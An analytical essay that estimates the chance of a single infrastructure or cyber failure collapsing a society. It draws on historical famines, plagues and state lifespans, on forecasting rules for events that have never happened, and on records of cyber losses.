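The mould that causes potato blight reached Ireland in 1845. About 3 million of the island's 8.5 million people lived almost entirely on potatoes, and most of them grew the same variety, the Lumper. Since all the plants were vulnerable to the same mould, this was a common-mode failure. Ireland lost roughly a third of its crop in 1845 and most of it in 1846. About a million people died in the following years, and at least another million emigrated.

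The blight also struck the Low Countries. The historians Eric Vanhaute, Richard Paping and Cormac Ó Gráda found that Belgium lost about 87 per cent of its potatoes in 1845, far more than Ireland did that year. In 1846 Ireland lost 88 per cent and Belgium 43. The crisis killed about 1 per cent of Belgium's population and about 12 per cent of Ireland's. Ireland's heavier losses in the second year can explain only part of that gap. Belgians also ate more grain, and more of them earned wages to buy it.

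The main dispute is how far the British government was to blame. In the summer of 1847 its soup kitchens fed about 3 million people a day, so it could provide relief on a huge scale. It then closed them and left local taxpayers, many of them close to ruin, to pay for relief. Critics see this as a deliberate choice to put economic doctrine before lives. Others reply that the lost crop was too large for any government of the time to replace in full.

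A country can keep order and still fail to feed a large part of its people, as Ireland did during the famine. Its government survived, the courts sat, the police enforced evictions, and landlords went on exporting grain. But for the poorest labourers, the famine was close to the end of their society, because death and emigration removed much of their class within a decade.

### The Black Death

Plague killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351, by the usual estimates. Most of Europe's societies survived, which suggests that losing even that many people does not by itself destroy a society.

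In England, where the plague's death rate was among the highest, Edward III postponed Parliament in 1349. That June the royal council issued an order to hold down wages, which had jumped because so few workers were left, and officials enforced it in the courts. By 1356 England could again send an army to France, where it captured King John II. France had lost its king and a large share of its people within ten years. Revolts followed in Paris and the countryside, but the monarchy survived.

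Historians still dispute how many people the plague killed. A 2022 study led by Adam Izdebski used pollen from 261 sites across Europe to track farming, which fell sharply in some regions, including parts of Scandinavia and France, but held steady or grew in others, such as Ireland and much of eastern Europe. Some places may have survived the plague because they largely escaped it. England did not escape, so its survival is stronger evidence that a society can withstand such a shock.

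The Black Death left fields, tools, animals and buildings intact, so survivors had more land each and could often demand better pay. A long power cut would instead leave people alive but stop the equipment that supplies them. The Black Death is therefore strong evidence that law and government can survive enormous loss of life, but much weaker evidence that they can survive the loss of infrastructure.

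Egypt is a closer comparison. Its farms depended on canals and dykes that needed a lot of maintenance every year, and after the plague too few people were left to do it. The historian Stuart Borsch has argued that, as a result, the plague damaged Egypt's economy for much longer than England's. Yet the Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

The Laki eruption of 1783 and 1784 poisoned Iceland's pastures and killed most of the island's sheep, and about a fifth of the population died. Icelandic society survived, and Denmark continued to govern the island.

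A physical disaster can wipe out a small society. In 1815 the eruption of Mount Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, destroyed the small kingdoms of Tambora and Pekat and immediately killed some 10,000 people. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, makes the same point about Pompeii and adds that such disasters rarely reach far enough to cause a wider collapse.

### Do states weaken with age?

If similar shocks ruin one society and spare another, the outcome must depend partly on the society. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, Kohler and colleagues (2023) tested whether states become easier to destroy as they get older. They used the lifespans of 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and checked the result against a second database of 291.

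Their method, survival analysis, comes from the study of human deaths. For each age, researchers count the states that reached it and work out what share ended soon afterwards. If 100 states reach the age of 50 and four end in the next ten years, the risk at that age is 4 per cent a decade. If states do not become more fragile as they get older, the risk should be no higher at 150. An earlier study of 42 empires, by Samuel Arbesman, found that their risk of ending did not change with age.

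In the larger sample, the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, who worked on the study, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern appeared in both databases and remained when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived.

The yearly risk that a state ends can be written as

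shocks per year × chance that a shock is fatal

If a serious drought, invasion or coup comes once every 20 years whatever a state's age, a rise in the yearly risk from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent means that the chance of any one shock being fatal has risen from 4 to 12 per cent. The archaeologist Tim Kohler drew this conclusion in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), where he said outside events are often "just triggers". The inference fails if older states also face more shocks, for example because they have longer borders and more enemies.

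The choice of which states to count could also exaggerate the rise. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes only states whose institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might be left out, which would make young states look safer than they were. This bias should mostly affect the first few decades, so it can hardly explain an increase that lasts for two centuries.

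The levelling-off in risk is harder to interpret. Fragile states drop out early, so those that reach 300 years may have been unusually sturdy from the start. Each could still be getting weaker while the group's average risk stays flat.

Archaeology provides some independent support for growing weakness. The BBC article describes studies of the first farmers in Europe and of the Pueblo societies in what is now the south-western United States. In both, populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before a collapse. The Pueblo crises came in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, an average gap of

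(1285 − 700) / 3 = 195 years

which is close to the two centuries over which risk rose in the study of states. Four crises are too few to establish a regular cycle.

A shock's size is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless we know how quickly the society has been recovering from smaller shocks. The data contain no modern states, so they can't be used to infer a country's risk from its age. If a country were taking longer and longer to recover from ordinary storms and power cuts, that would be a better reason for concern than its age.

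### Tainter's diminishing returns

Tainter offers one explanation of why societies weaken. They solve problems by adding officials, specialists, armies and public works, which they must pay for every year. The first additions bring large benefits because people tackle the easiest problems first. Later additions bring smaller benefits but cost as much or more.

Suppose each new layer of government takes 5 units a year to run. The first brings in 20 units, and each later one brings in half as much as the one before.

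| Layers of government | Benefit of the newest layer | Yearly surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 13.75 |

The society can absorb a shock of 15 units with four layers but not with five. The fifth layer has made it more elaborate and less able to cope, and its people may decide that they no longer get back as much from the system as they put in. In Tainter's view, collapse can then be a sensible way to save money.

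Rome is the standard example. Early conquests were so profitable that the state stopped taxing its own citizens. Later wars cost more than they brought in, but the empire still had to pay its soldiers and officials, so emperors put less silver in the coins. Roman also cites Tainter's evidence on modern research. In 1958 the United States needed twice as many scientists and engineers and three times the investment to produce the same number of patent applications as in 1946.

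Kemp instead calls inequality "the master variable behind crisis and collapse", NZCity reports. In this account, societies handle outside shocks fairly well at first but weaken as wealth and power become concentrated. The cost of government matters less on this view than who pays for it and who benefits. Roman's survey contains a possible reply for Tainter's side, that social conflict exists in every society and so cannot explain why one falls when it does. Kemp can answer that inequality tends to increase over time, so old societies differ from young ones.

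Tainter's theory also doesn't easily explain why the eastern half of the Roman Empire, which was richer and at least as complex as the western half, lasted almost a thousand years longer. Tainter argues that the eastern empire saved itself in the seventh century by becoming simpler, with cheaper armies and fewer officials. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because one can always say that a society that survived had simplified enough. The mathematician and historian Peter Turchin wants to turn such theories into equations that the evidence could contradict, but Tainter doubts that equations can capture a whole society.

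### Slow endings and fast weapons

Most famous collapses took far longer than any power cut. Kemp (2025) writes in *Goliath's Curse* that the western Roman Empire took most of a century to go from one emperor to a patchwork of kingdoms, and that the Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed over a similar period. Cahokia, a city of pyramids near the Mississippi, lost half its people in 50 years. People who expect collapse to be slow argue that predicting one within weeks requires unusually good evidence.

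Some endings were faster. Kemp writes that China's Han dynasty fell within five years of a small uprising, though its last emperor kept the title for another three decades. The Incas lost their capital within a year. In both cases the rulers lost political control quickly, but farmers did not stop producing food when the capital fell.

The usual objection, that old societies are the wrong reference class for modern dangers, is a good argument about nuclear war but less convincing about a breach. Governments now hold around 10,000 nuclear warheads and could destroy a city in seconds, which no Roman could do. A breach would leave fields, roads and people largely unharmed unless it set off a nuclear war.

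The better reason for doubt is that people now depend more on supplies from elsewhere. About nine in ten subjects of the Roman Empire lived in the countryside and farmed, so most could still eat if the government disappeared. More than half of the world's people now live in cities, and even farmers need diesel and electric pumps. Kemp notes that past collapses usually hit cities much harder than villages. A modern society could therefore run short of necessities within days, and ancient history offers little guidance about that situation.

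Modern societies can also repair things faster. Repairing one dam at Marib took 14,000 camels, while aircraft brought food to Puerto Rico and foreign engineers helped keep Ukraine's grid running. The old cases suggest that a breakdown becomes permanent when the people who could repair it have left, lost power or turned on one another. They are of little use for judging how quickly a crisis could begin.

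### How famous collapses mislead

Historians of collapse can make the same mistake Perrow found in accident investigators, by studying the shock that came before a collapse and ignoring similar shocks the society survived. Roman calls such explanations cherry-picking. Minoan Crete had survived earlier earthquakes, Rome had fought off earlier invasions, and Maya cities had competed with one another for centuries before their decline.

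Lists of states that ended also include many endings that were not collapses. The MOROS data, from which the 324 states come, can count Rome's change from a republic to an empire as the end of a state. They also include Chinese dynasties that a general overthrew while the country carried on. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the data, describes a stricter version in which a state must lose its independence for more than 25 years. Even this version would count a state that became a peaceful and prosperous province of a foreign empire.

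The data also omit some of the most famous collapses, including those of the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus Valley civilisation and Easter Island. These were among 30 societies Kemp left out because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. The study is therefore better evidence about how governments end than about how whole societies do.

Written accounts can exaggerate what people suffered, since rulers and their scribes wrote most of them. When Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up around 2150 BC, a provincial governor named Ankhtifi had an inscription carved claiming that starving people had eaten their children. Ankhtifi had a motive to exaggerate, because the inscription presents him as the region's saviour. Kemp reports that archaeologists have found little sign of mass death, and that ordinary people's tombs became richer.

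Kemp makes a similar argument about Somalia, whose central government fell in 1991. A decade later, infant mortality was down by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent. But this comparison leaves out the worst period, the first two years, when famine and civil war killed more than 200,000 Somalis. A society may end up better off after a collapse and still suffer terribly in the meantime.

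Some gaps in the evidence make collapse look rarer or milder than it was. Villagers leave fewer remains than kings do, so archaeologists often cannot tell whether the people of an abandoned city moved away or died. A small society that disappeared completely may have left nobody to write about it. These gaps matter less for large states with literate neighbours, and such states are also a better comparison for a modern country.

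### Which cases count

Under a strict definition, one failure ends a society if it strikes a working society and, within a few years, causes most of its people to lose order and necessities for a long time. Under a loose definition, one event only has to trigger the end of a state or settlement, even if it was already weak and most of its people survived.

| Case | Strict definition | Loose definition |
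|---|---|---|
| Angkor | No, because its centre had been declining for decades | Doubtful, because the elite may have left before the canals failed |
| Marib | No, because its kingdom had already fallen | Yes for the oasis |
| Atahualpa's capture | No, because civil war had split the empire and conquest followed | Yes |
| Irish famine | No, because government continued and most people survived | No, though it destroyed much of the poorest class |
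| Black Death in England | No | No |
| Tambora, 1815 | Yes, for two very small kingdoms | Yes |

Atahualpa's capture best supports the strong claim, since it shows that a small attacker who seizes the centre of a divided state can bring it down within a year. The Tambora eruption meets the strict definition only because it physically destroyed almost everything the two kingdoms had. None of these cases shows a single breakdown ending a healthy society of millions.

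## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

No breach has ever collapsed a society, but that does not make the probability zero. We learn much more about a surgeon's risk of losing a patient from ten thousand operations without a death than from ten. Statisticians have simple rules for estimating the chance of an event that has not happened yet, but the estimate depends heavily on which past cases one counts.

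### The outside view

Most people forecast by thinking through the case in front of them, including who is involved, what could go wrong and in what order. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the "internal approach" and also recommended an "external approach", which starts from how similar cases turned out. Forecasters now usually call these the inside view and the outside view, terms that Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) helped to spread in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*.

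*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the best-known example from that paper. In 1976 Kahneman was helping to write a school curriculum in Israel, and his team's guesses for how long a complete draft would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague who knew the field how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. The colleague said that about 40 per cent had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team took about eight more years. Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the colleague's figures was "surely a fluke", and that a well-chosen reference class gives only a rough estimate.

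The inside view makes plans look too safe because a plan can fail in many ways. If a building project faces 20 independent causes of delay, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one delay is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

Stories of disaster are less likely than they seem, because every step has to happen. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is only about 33 per cent.

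Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to ignore the details of a case. Their advice was to start from the average of the class and move towards one's own impression only as far as such impressions have proved reliable. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. The editor can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, so they score this skill as 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is

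4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

Nobody has a record of correctly predicting which breach will collapse a society, so under Kahneman and Tversky's procedure a forecast should stay close to the average for its class of events. They acknowledged that they had not systematically tested the procedure, and that some problems are so unusual that little relevant data exists.

### From a question to a rate

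Applied to collapse, an outside view takes five steps:

1. Define the event, here societal collapse, before looking at the data.
2. Choose the reference class, such as large cyberattacks or serious power failures.
3. Count the cases and the exposure, meaning the number of chances the event had to occur. Exposure can be a number of incidents or of years.
4. Compute a rate, and say whether it is per incident or per year.
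5. State the uncertainty, including doubt about whether the class was the right one.

Choosing a reference class involves a trade-off between how many cases it contains and how similar they are. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of predicting a novel's sales. One could look at all hardback novels, which provide plenty of data but have little in common, or at books by the same author, which are more alike but may number only three.

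People are also bad at judging their own uncertainty. When researchers asked for ranges that should contain the true answer 98 per cent of the time, the answer typically fell outside the range more than 25 per cent of the time. Weather forecasters did much better, probably because they make similar forecasts every day and soon find out whether they were right, which people forecasting collapse cannot do.

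### Two rules for zero occurrences

The obvious estimate divides the number of occurrences by the number of cases, which gives exactly zero for anything that has not happened yet. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better one, the *rule of succession*. After *n* cases without an occurrence, it puts the chance of an occurrence in the next case at

1 / (n + 2)

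The proof needs no calculus. Let the unknown chance *p* be a random number between 0 and 1. For each case, draw another random number, and let the event occur if this number is below *p*. There are n + 2 random numbers in total (*p*, one for each of the n past cases, and one for the next case), and every ordering of them is equally likely.

- A clean record means that *p* is the lowest of the first n + 1 numbers, which has probability 1/(n + 1).
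- For a clean record followed by an occurrence, the newest number must be the lowest of all and *p* the second lowest. This has probability 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)].
- Dividing the second probability by the first gives 1/(n + 2).

The rule assumes that all cases carry the same risk and that one outcome does not affect another. It also assumes that, before seeing any data, we thought every value of *p* equally likely. With no cases, it therefore gives a chance of one half. Nobody believes that half of all cyberattacks would collapse a country, so the rule starts far too high and needs data to bring the estimate down. Laplace used it to calculate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, but added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident.

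The *rule of three* answers another question: how high could the risk be before a clean record became surprising? If each case has a chance *p*, the chance of *n* cases without an occurrence is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3 / n

If the true risk were higher than this, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5 per cent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. The rule needs no starting belief about *p*, but like Laplace's, it assumes that the risks are equal and independent.

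The result is an upper limit, and treating it as an estimate can mislead badly. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new dye for X-rays that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the risk. But the old dye caused reactions in only 0.15 per cent of patients, and the new one was probably similar. Taking this into account, they put the risk at 0.022 per cent, with an upper limit of 0.11 per cent.

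Using the upper limit as a precaution can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she was ill came to 1.8 per cent using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-alarm rate, but 5.3 per cent using the team's best estimate of that rate. Similarly, exaggerating how often ordinary failures collapse societies makes any extra danger from AI look small by comparison.

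### Twenty-four cases or 4,500

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 major cyber events since 1998 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million. The Dutch database that Luiijf and colleagues used held about 4,500 serious infrastructure disruptions worldwide by June 2009. Neither set includes the collapse of a society.

| | Major cyber events | Infrastructure disruptions |
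|---|---|---|
| Cases | 24 | 4,500 |
| Collapses | 0 | 0 |
| Rule of succession, per event | 3.8% | 0.02% |
| Rule of three, upper limit | 12.5% | 0.07% |

The rule of three is slightly inaccurate for only 24 cases, and the exact limit is 11.7 per cent. This correction is much smaller than the difference between the columns. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of collapse is about 173 times as high for a cyber event as for an infrastructure disruption (4,502 / 26).

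This gap comes from the number of cases counted, so it is not evidence that cyber events are more dangerous. When there are no collapses, both formulas depend only on that number, which depends on which events the researcher chose to include. If Johansmeyer had counted only events at least as costly as NotPetya, ten would have remained, and Laplace's rule would have given 8.3 per cent. Including thousands of minor attacks would have brought the figure close to zero, even though the same attacks had occurred.

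Converting to years reverses the order. The 24 cyber events happened over about 27 years, so the chance of a collapse somewhere in the world comes to

(24 / 27) × (1 / 26) ≈ 3.4 per cent a year

If the 4,500 disruptions happened over about nine years, the same calculation gives

(4,500 / 9) × (1 / 4,502) ≈ 11 per cent a year

The number of events nearly cancels out, leaving an annual estimate of roughly one divided by the length of the record in years. Infrastructure looks more dangerous only because the count stopped in 2009. No country has collapsed from such a failure since then either, and including those years would lower the figure to about 4 per cent. Spread evenly over some 200 countries, that is 0.02 per cent a year for each. The same record of no collapses can therefore give 11 per cent or 0.02 per cent, depending on the period and on whether the estimate covers one country or all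 of them.

Each column gives an estimate by someone who knows only the number of cases. That person could reasonably reach a different answer, so neither column gives the definitive base rate. Winkler and colleagues describe several standard ways to represent complete ignorance. For the 24 cyber events, three of these give 3.8 per cent, 2 per cent and zero.

People with relevant knowledge can include it in their estimate. An engineer who has studied power grids might put the risk of collapse at 1 in 1,000 per event, with as much confidence as if one collapse had occurred in 1,000 past cases. Another 24 events without a collapse would lower that estimate only to 1 in 1,024, so the list of cyber events should hardly change the engineer's mind. Using the 4,500 disruptions instead would lower it to 1 in 5,500, if they were equally relevant.

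### What could favour one class

The best reason to prefer a reference class is that its events could have caused the outcome. Most of the 4,500 disruptions could not have caused a collapse. A power cut that affects 100,000 customers has practically no chance of collapsing a large country, so including thousands of them lowers the calculated rate without testing the claim. If only 50 of the disruptions were severe enough to test it, Laplace's rule would give 1.9 per cent, much closer to the figure for cyber events.

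The cyber events include deliberate attacks that spread through shared software, as the feared breach would, but most of the harm was to data and office computers. A breach that blacked out a country for weeks would be an extreme case in either class of events.

Researchers could test whether to pool attacks and accidents by looking at less severe outcomes, some of which have occurred. They could count how many events in each class led to a national blackout lasting more than a day, or to more than 1,000 deaths. If attacks did so much more often than accidents of similar size, pooling the two would understate the danger from attacks. If the rates were similar, the larger class would be the better guide because it has more data.

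Whether the events are independent also matters, but much less. WannaCry and NotPetya exploited the same Windows flaw within two months of each other, so they are not fully independent tests. If cascades are as common worldwide as in the European part of the Dutch data, about 3,200 of the 4,500 disruptions were not triggered by another disruption. Counting only those raises Laplace's figure from 0.02 to 0.03 per cent.

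Some critics reject such estimates altogether for AI. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) looked at how often a newly capable species has driven others extinct, as a guide to what superintelligent AI might do. The share of species lost ranged from zero to 67 per cent, depending on the cases chosen. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such comparisons give no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

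That is a strong objection to base rates for extinction by AI. It is a weaker objection to base rates for collapse after a breach, because most of the chain is familiar and only the attacker is unfamiliar. Engineers have restarted many failed power grids, and governments have fed many cities cut off from supplies.

### How often catastrophes have happened

Counting catastrophes of every kind avoids having to choose between cyberattacks and power cuts. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, did this in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, using lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Steinhardt defines a catastrophe as an event that killed at least 0.1 per cent of the world's population, and a strict catastrophe as one that killed at least 1 per cent within a decade.

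Steinhardt found 85 catastrophes, of which 33 were wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics. Seventeen met the strict definition, all of them wars, famines or epidemics, and 11 of these have occurred since 1500. The rates for catastrophes lasting less than a decade are:

| Share of humanity killed | Rate per year | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1% | 0.08 | Slightly less than once a decade |
| At least 1% | 0.02 | Twice a century |
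| At least 10% | 0.002 | Once in five centuries |

Among catastrophes that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity, those ten times as deadly are about a tenth as frequent. If this pattern holds, catastrophes that kill 10 per cent of humanity occur at a rate of 0.002 a year, so the chance of one in the next 25 years is 0.002 × 25 = 5 per cent. At that rate, we would expect only about one such event since 1500, so the estimate depends heavily on the pattern being right.

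The number of recorded catastrophes also jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt suspects that many earlier catastrophes went unrecorded, which would make the estimated long-run rate too low. But famines fell from nine in the first half of the twentieth century to one in the second, and major wars fell from five to one. Steinhardt hopes that the improvement in food supply will last, but is less confident that the decline in wars will.

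These rates measure mass death, not collapse. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 is on the list, although China's government survived it. A country of 5 million people could collapse and lose a fifth of its population without making the list, because a million deaths is far below the 0.1 per cent threshold, which is now about 8 million. Steinhardt's count is more useful for showing what great catastrophes have in common.

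Many had several causes at once. Famine weakened people before some of the worst epidemics, and political unrest or a change in climate often came before the famine. Steinhardt also looked at extinctions of animal species and sorted the main causes of both kinds of disaster into three groups:

- natural events that are already regional or global in scale, such as droughts;
- new organisms that copy themselves and are well adapted to their victims, such as germs and invasive species;
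- coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power.

Each past cause of catastrophe either started out large or had a way of becoming large. Steinhardt uses this to argue that history is still relevant to new technology. People have invented many technologies, and none has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale, so newness alone should not raise our estimate much above the historical rate. A technology deserves special concern if it shares properties with past causes, as an engineered virus does by copying itself.

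This argument is sensible, but it relies on another count of zero. If there have been 100 major technologies and no catastrophe, the rule of three still allows a risk of up to 3 per cent for the next one. The count also depends on how one assigns blame, since guns and ocean-going ships contributed to disasters that Steinhardt lists as wars and epidemics.

Steinhardt thinks that AI shares several of the dangerous properties because it can copy itself and coordinate, so he adds 10 percentage points to the 5 per cent. A computer worm also copies itself, so it can spread widely, as a germ does. But a worm infects computers rather than people, so it can kill many people only if services then fail for a long time. The resemblance therefore makes the first link in the chain more likely but has little effect on the likelihood of the last two.

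### Looking back from societies that survived

A record without failures is weaker evidence of safety if a failure would have left nobody to record it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes an example from physics. Some people feared that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that particles from space had been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and the Earth was still there. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, everyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had survived by luck.

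A simple model shows when this matters. Let *c* be the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)ⁿ, and let *q* be the share of potential researchers who would still be around after a disaster. If we treat ourselves as a random pick from the researchers who remain, the chance that we see a clean record is

c / [c + q × (1 − c)]

Take a 10 per cent risk per event and 24 events, so that *c* is about 8 per cent.

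| What the disaster leaves | *q* | Chance of seeing a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone able to study it | 1 | 8% |
| Nine researchers in ten | 0.9 | 9% |
| One researcher in ten | 0.1 | 46% |
| Nobody | 0 | 100% |

People can only observe a past without human extinction, however high the risk was, so humanity's survival cannot by itself show that the risk is low. Philosophers dispute whether we should treat ourselves as a random pick, but the model shows why extinction is a special case. If one country collapsed, billions of people elsewhere could still record it, as Spanish and Inca writers recorded the fall of the Inca Empire. Survivor bias therefore hardly affects the estimate for a single modern country. It would matter more for a worldwide collapse that left few people with the time or means to study history.

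### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues also point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for a sound argument. The full probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the report would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

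A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The error can be in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy. It released 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

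The effect of this correction depends on how small the original estimate was. The figures below are based on an assumed 10 per cent chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 per cent chance of collapse per event.

| Original estimate | After allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 3.8% (24 cyber events) | 3.6% |
| 0.02% (4,500 disruptions) | 0.12% |
| One in 10 billion (five links at 1% each) | 0.1% |

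The estimate from cyber events falls slightly, while the estimate from infrastructure disruptions rises more than fivefold. The last row shows the estimate of a sceptic who gives each of the five links a 1 per cent chance and multiplies them as if they were independent. That estimate rises ten-million-fold, so nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the sceptic has made a mistake. A claim that collapse is nearly impossible needs much better support than a claim that it is unlikely.

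The problem is usually worse for extinction, because calculated probabilities are often tiny and there are no past human extinctions to check them against. One safety study of an American accelerator used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion a year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong. A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, so this is not a 0.3 per cent chance of disaster. But nobody knows how likely disaster would be if the argument were wrong, and that unknown probability would dominate the final estimate.

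Estimates of collapse are easier to check. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a model on smaller and more common disasters, and there have been many blackouts, bank runs and famines to test it on. They also recommend finding separate arguments for the same conclusion, so that one can hold if another fails. Arguments from the record of cyberattacks and from the history of famines are partly separate, but they give less protection against error if both assume, for example, that help will arrive from outside.

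## What recorded cyber losses imply about larger ones

No cyberattack has ever caused a country to collapse, but many have caused smaller losses. Analysts can use records of those losses to estimate how often much larger ones will occur, just as engineers use records of ordinary floods to estimate how often extreme ones will. These estimates are only as reliable as the records, which for cyber losses are short and full of doubtful figures.

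### Twenty-four costly events

The 24 major cyber events in the last section come from Johansmeyer, whose $800 million threshold is in 2025 dollars. A threshold of $1 billion would have excluded two of them. The losses add up to about $356 billion from 1998 to 2024, or $14.8 billion per event. (A summary by category in the same paper adds up to $378 billion, so it must contain a slip.)

The worst year was 2003, with losses of more than $130 billion. The two costliest events were SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, worms that spread by email and cost about $73 billion each. NotPetya ranks tenth, and no event since 2009 has reached the average loss.

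Johansmeyer published an earlier version in 2024, with 21 events totalling $310.4 billion. The three events added since appear to be those of 2024, including the CrowdStrike failure, and account for only $4.3 billion of the increase. Most of the rest comes from converting old losses into newer dollars. The conversions match a flat inflation rate of 3 per cent a year, which is a little too high. Adjusting by actual US consumer prices would put the SoBig loss at about $65 billion.

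Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* attributes $40 billion of the losses to states. That matches the sum of three events on the list: Yaha ($21.7 billion), NotPetya ($13 billion) and WannaCry ($5.2 billion). These three make up about 11 per cent of the total. Yaha was a worm from a feud between Indian and Pakistani hackers. Its cost rests on a single estimate, and it is not clear that a government was behind the worm. Without Yaha, the states' share falls to 5 per cent.

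### How far to trust the early figures

Johansmeyer acknowledges that the sources include popular lists of the worst computer viruses, which often copy one another. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". Johansmeyer settled on $1 billion and called the choice "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

A bigger problem is the reliance on one security firm, mi2g, which gave no method for its estimates. Its figures determined the loss estimates chosen for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which make up 57 per cent of the total. Other experts accused mi2g of spreading fear, and Johansmeyer oddly suggests that their criticism is a sign of the firm's credibility.

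The original estimate of $38 billion for MyDoom looks too high. The worm probably infected no more than about two million computers, which implies a loss of at least $19,000 per computer. Clogged email also wasted other people's time, but that can hardly account for so large a total. Another source put the loss at between $4 billion and $22 billion. Using the lowest published estimate for each of the four costliest events would cut the 27-year total by a third, to about $241 billion.

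*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes WannaCry, at about $1 billion in damage, and NotPetya, at about $10 billion, as plausibly the most damaging cyberattacks ever. Analysts disagree about whether the largest cyber loss so far was about $10 billion or more than $70 billion.

Johansmeyer correctly points out that exaggerated estimates would strengthen the main conclusion, because the true damage would be even smaller. But they would weaken a different conclusion, that cyber catastrophes have become much less severe. About 93 per cent of the recorded losses came before the end of 2008. The mi2g estimates date from 2003 and 2004, while several later ones come from the White House and from firms that model losses for insurers. Some of the decline may therefore reflect a change in who made the estimates.

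### Storms, thefts and shocks

Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024, nearly as much as all 24 cyber events together. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, a slide presentation by Johansmeyer (2026), puts that year's natural disaster losses at $635.8 billion. Either figure is far above cyber losses in their worst year. Two different states launched WannaCry and NotPetya within weeks of each other, and the two attacks together cost about a fifth as much as Hurricane Ida did in 2021.

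Johansmeyer concludes that economies can absorb such losses, and that governments should focus more on recovery and not rush to promise insurers a bailout. Johansmeyer is also a reinsurance broker who argues that exaggerated fears keep money out of cyber insurance. Brokers have a commercial interest in easing those fears, although security firms also have one in raising them.

The comparison with natural disasters also leaves out much cyber damage. The list excludes smaller events and large attacks on single companies, such as the one on Jaguar Land Rover, even though that attack hurt thousands of other organisations. Yet it includes the attack on Change Healthcare, which was also a single company, and one that many others relied on.

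Ordinary cybercrime costs far more. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, estimate the yearly total at about $500 billion, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals and businesses each lose about $200 billion of this, and the rest is extra spending on defence. The team extrapolated from surveys of British businesses and American individuals to the whole world.

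A cruder calculation starts from the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. If victims report a tenth of what they lose, and losses elsewhere are in proportion to the size of the economy, the world total is

$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 ≈ $631 billion

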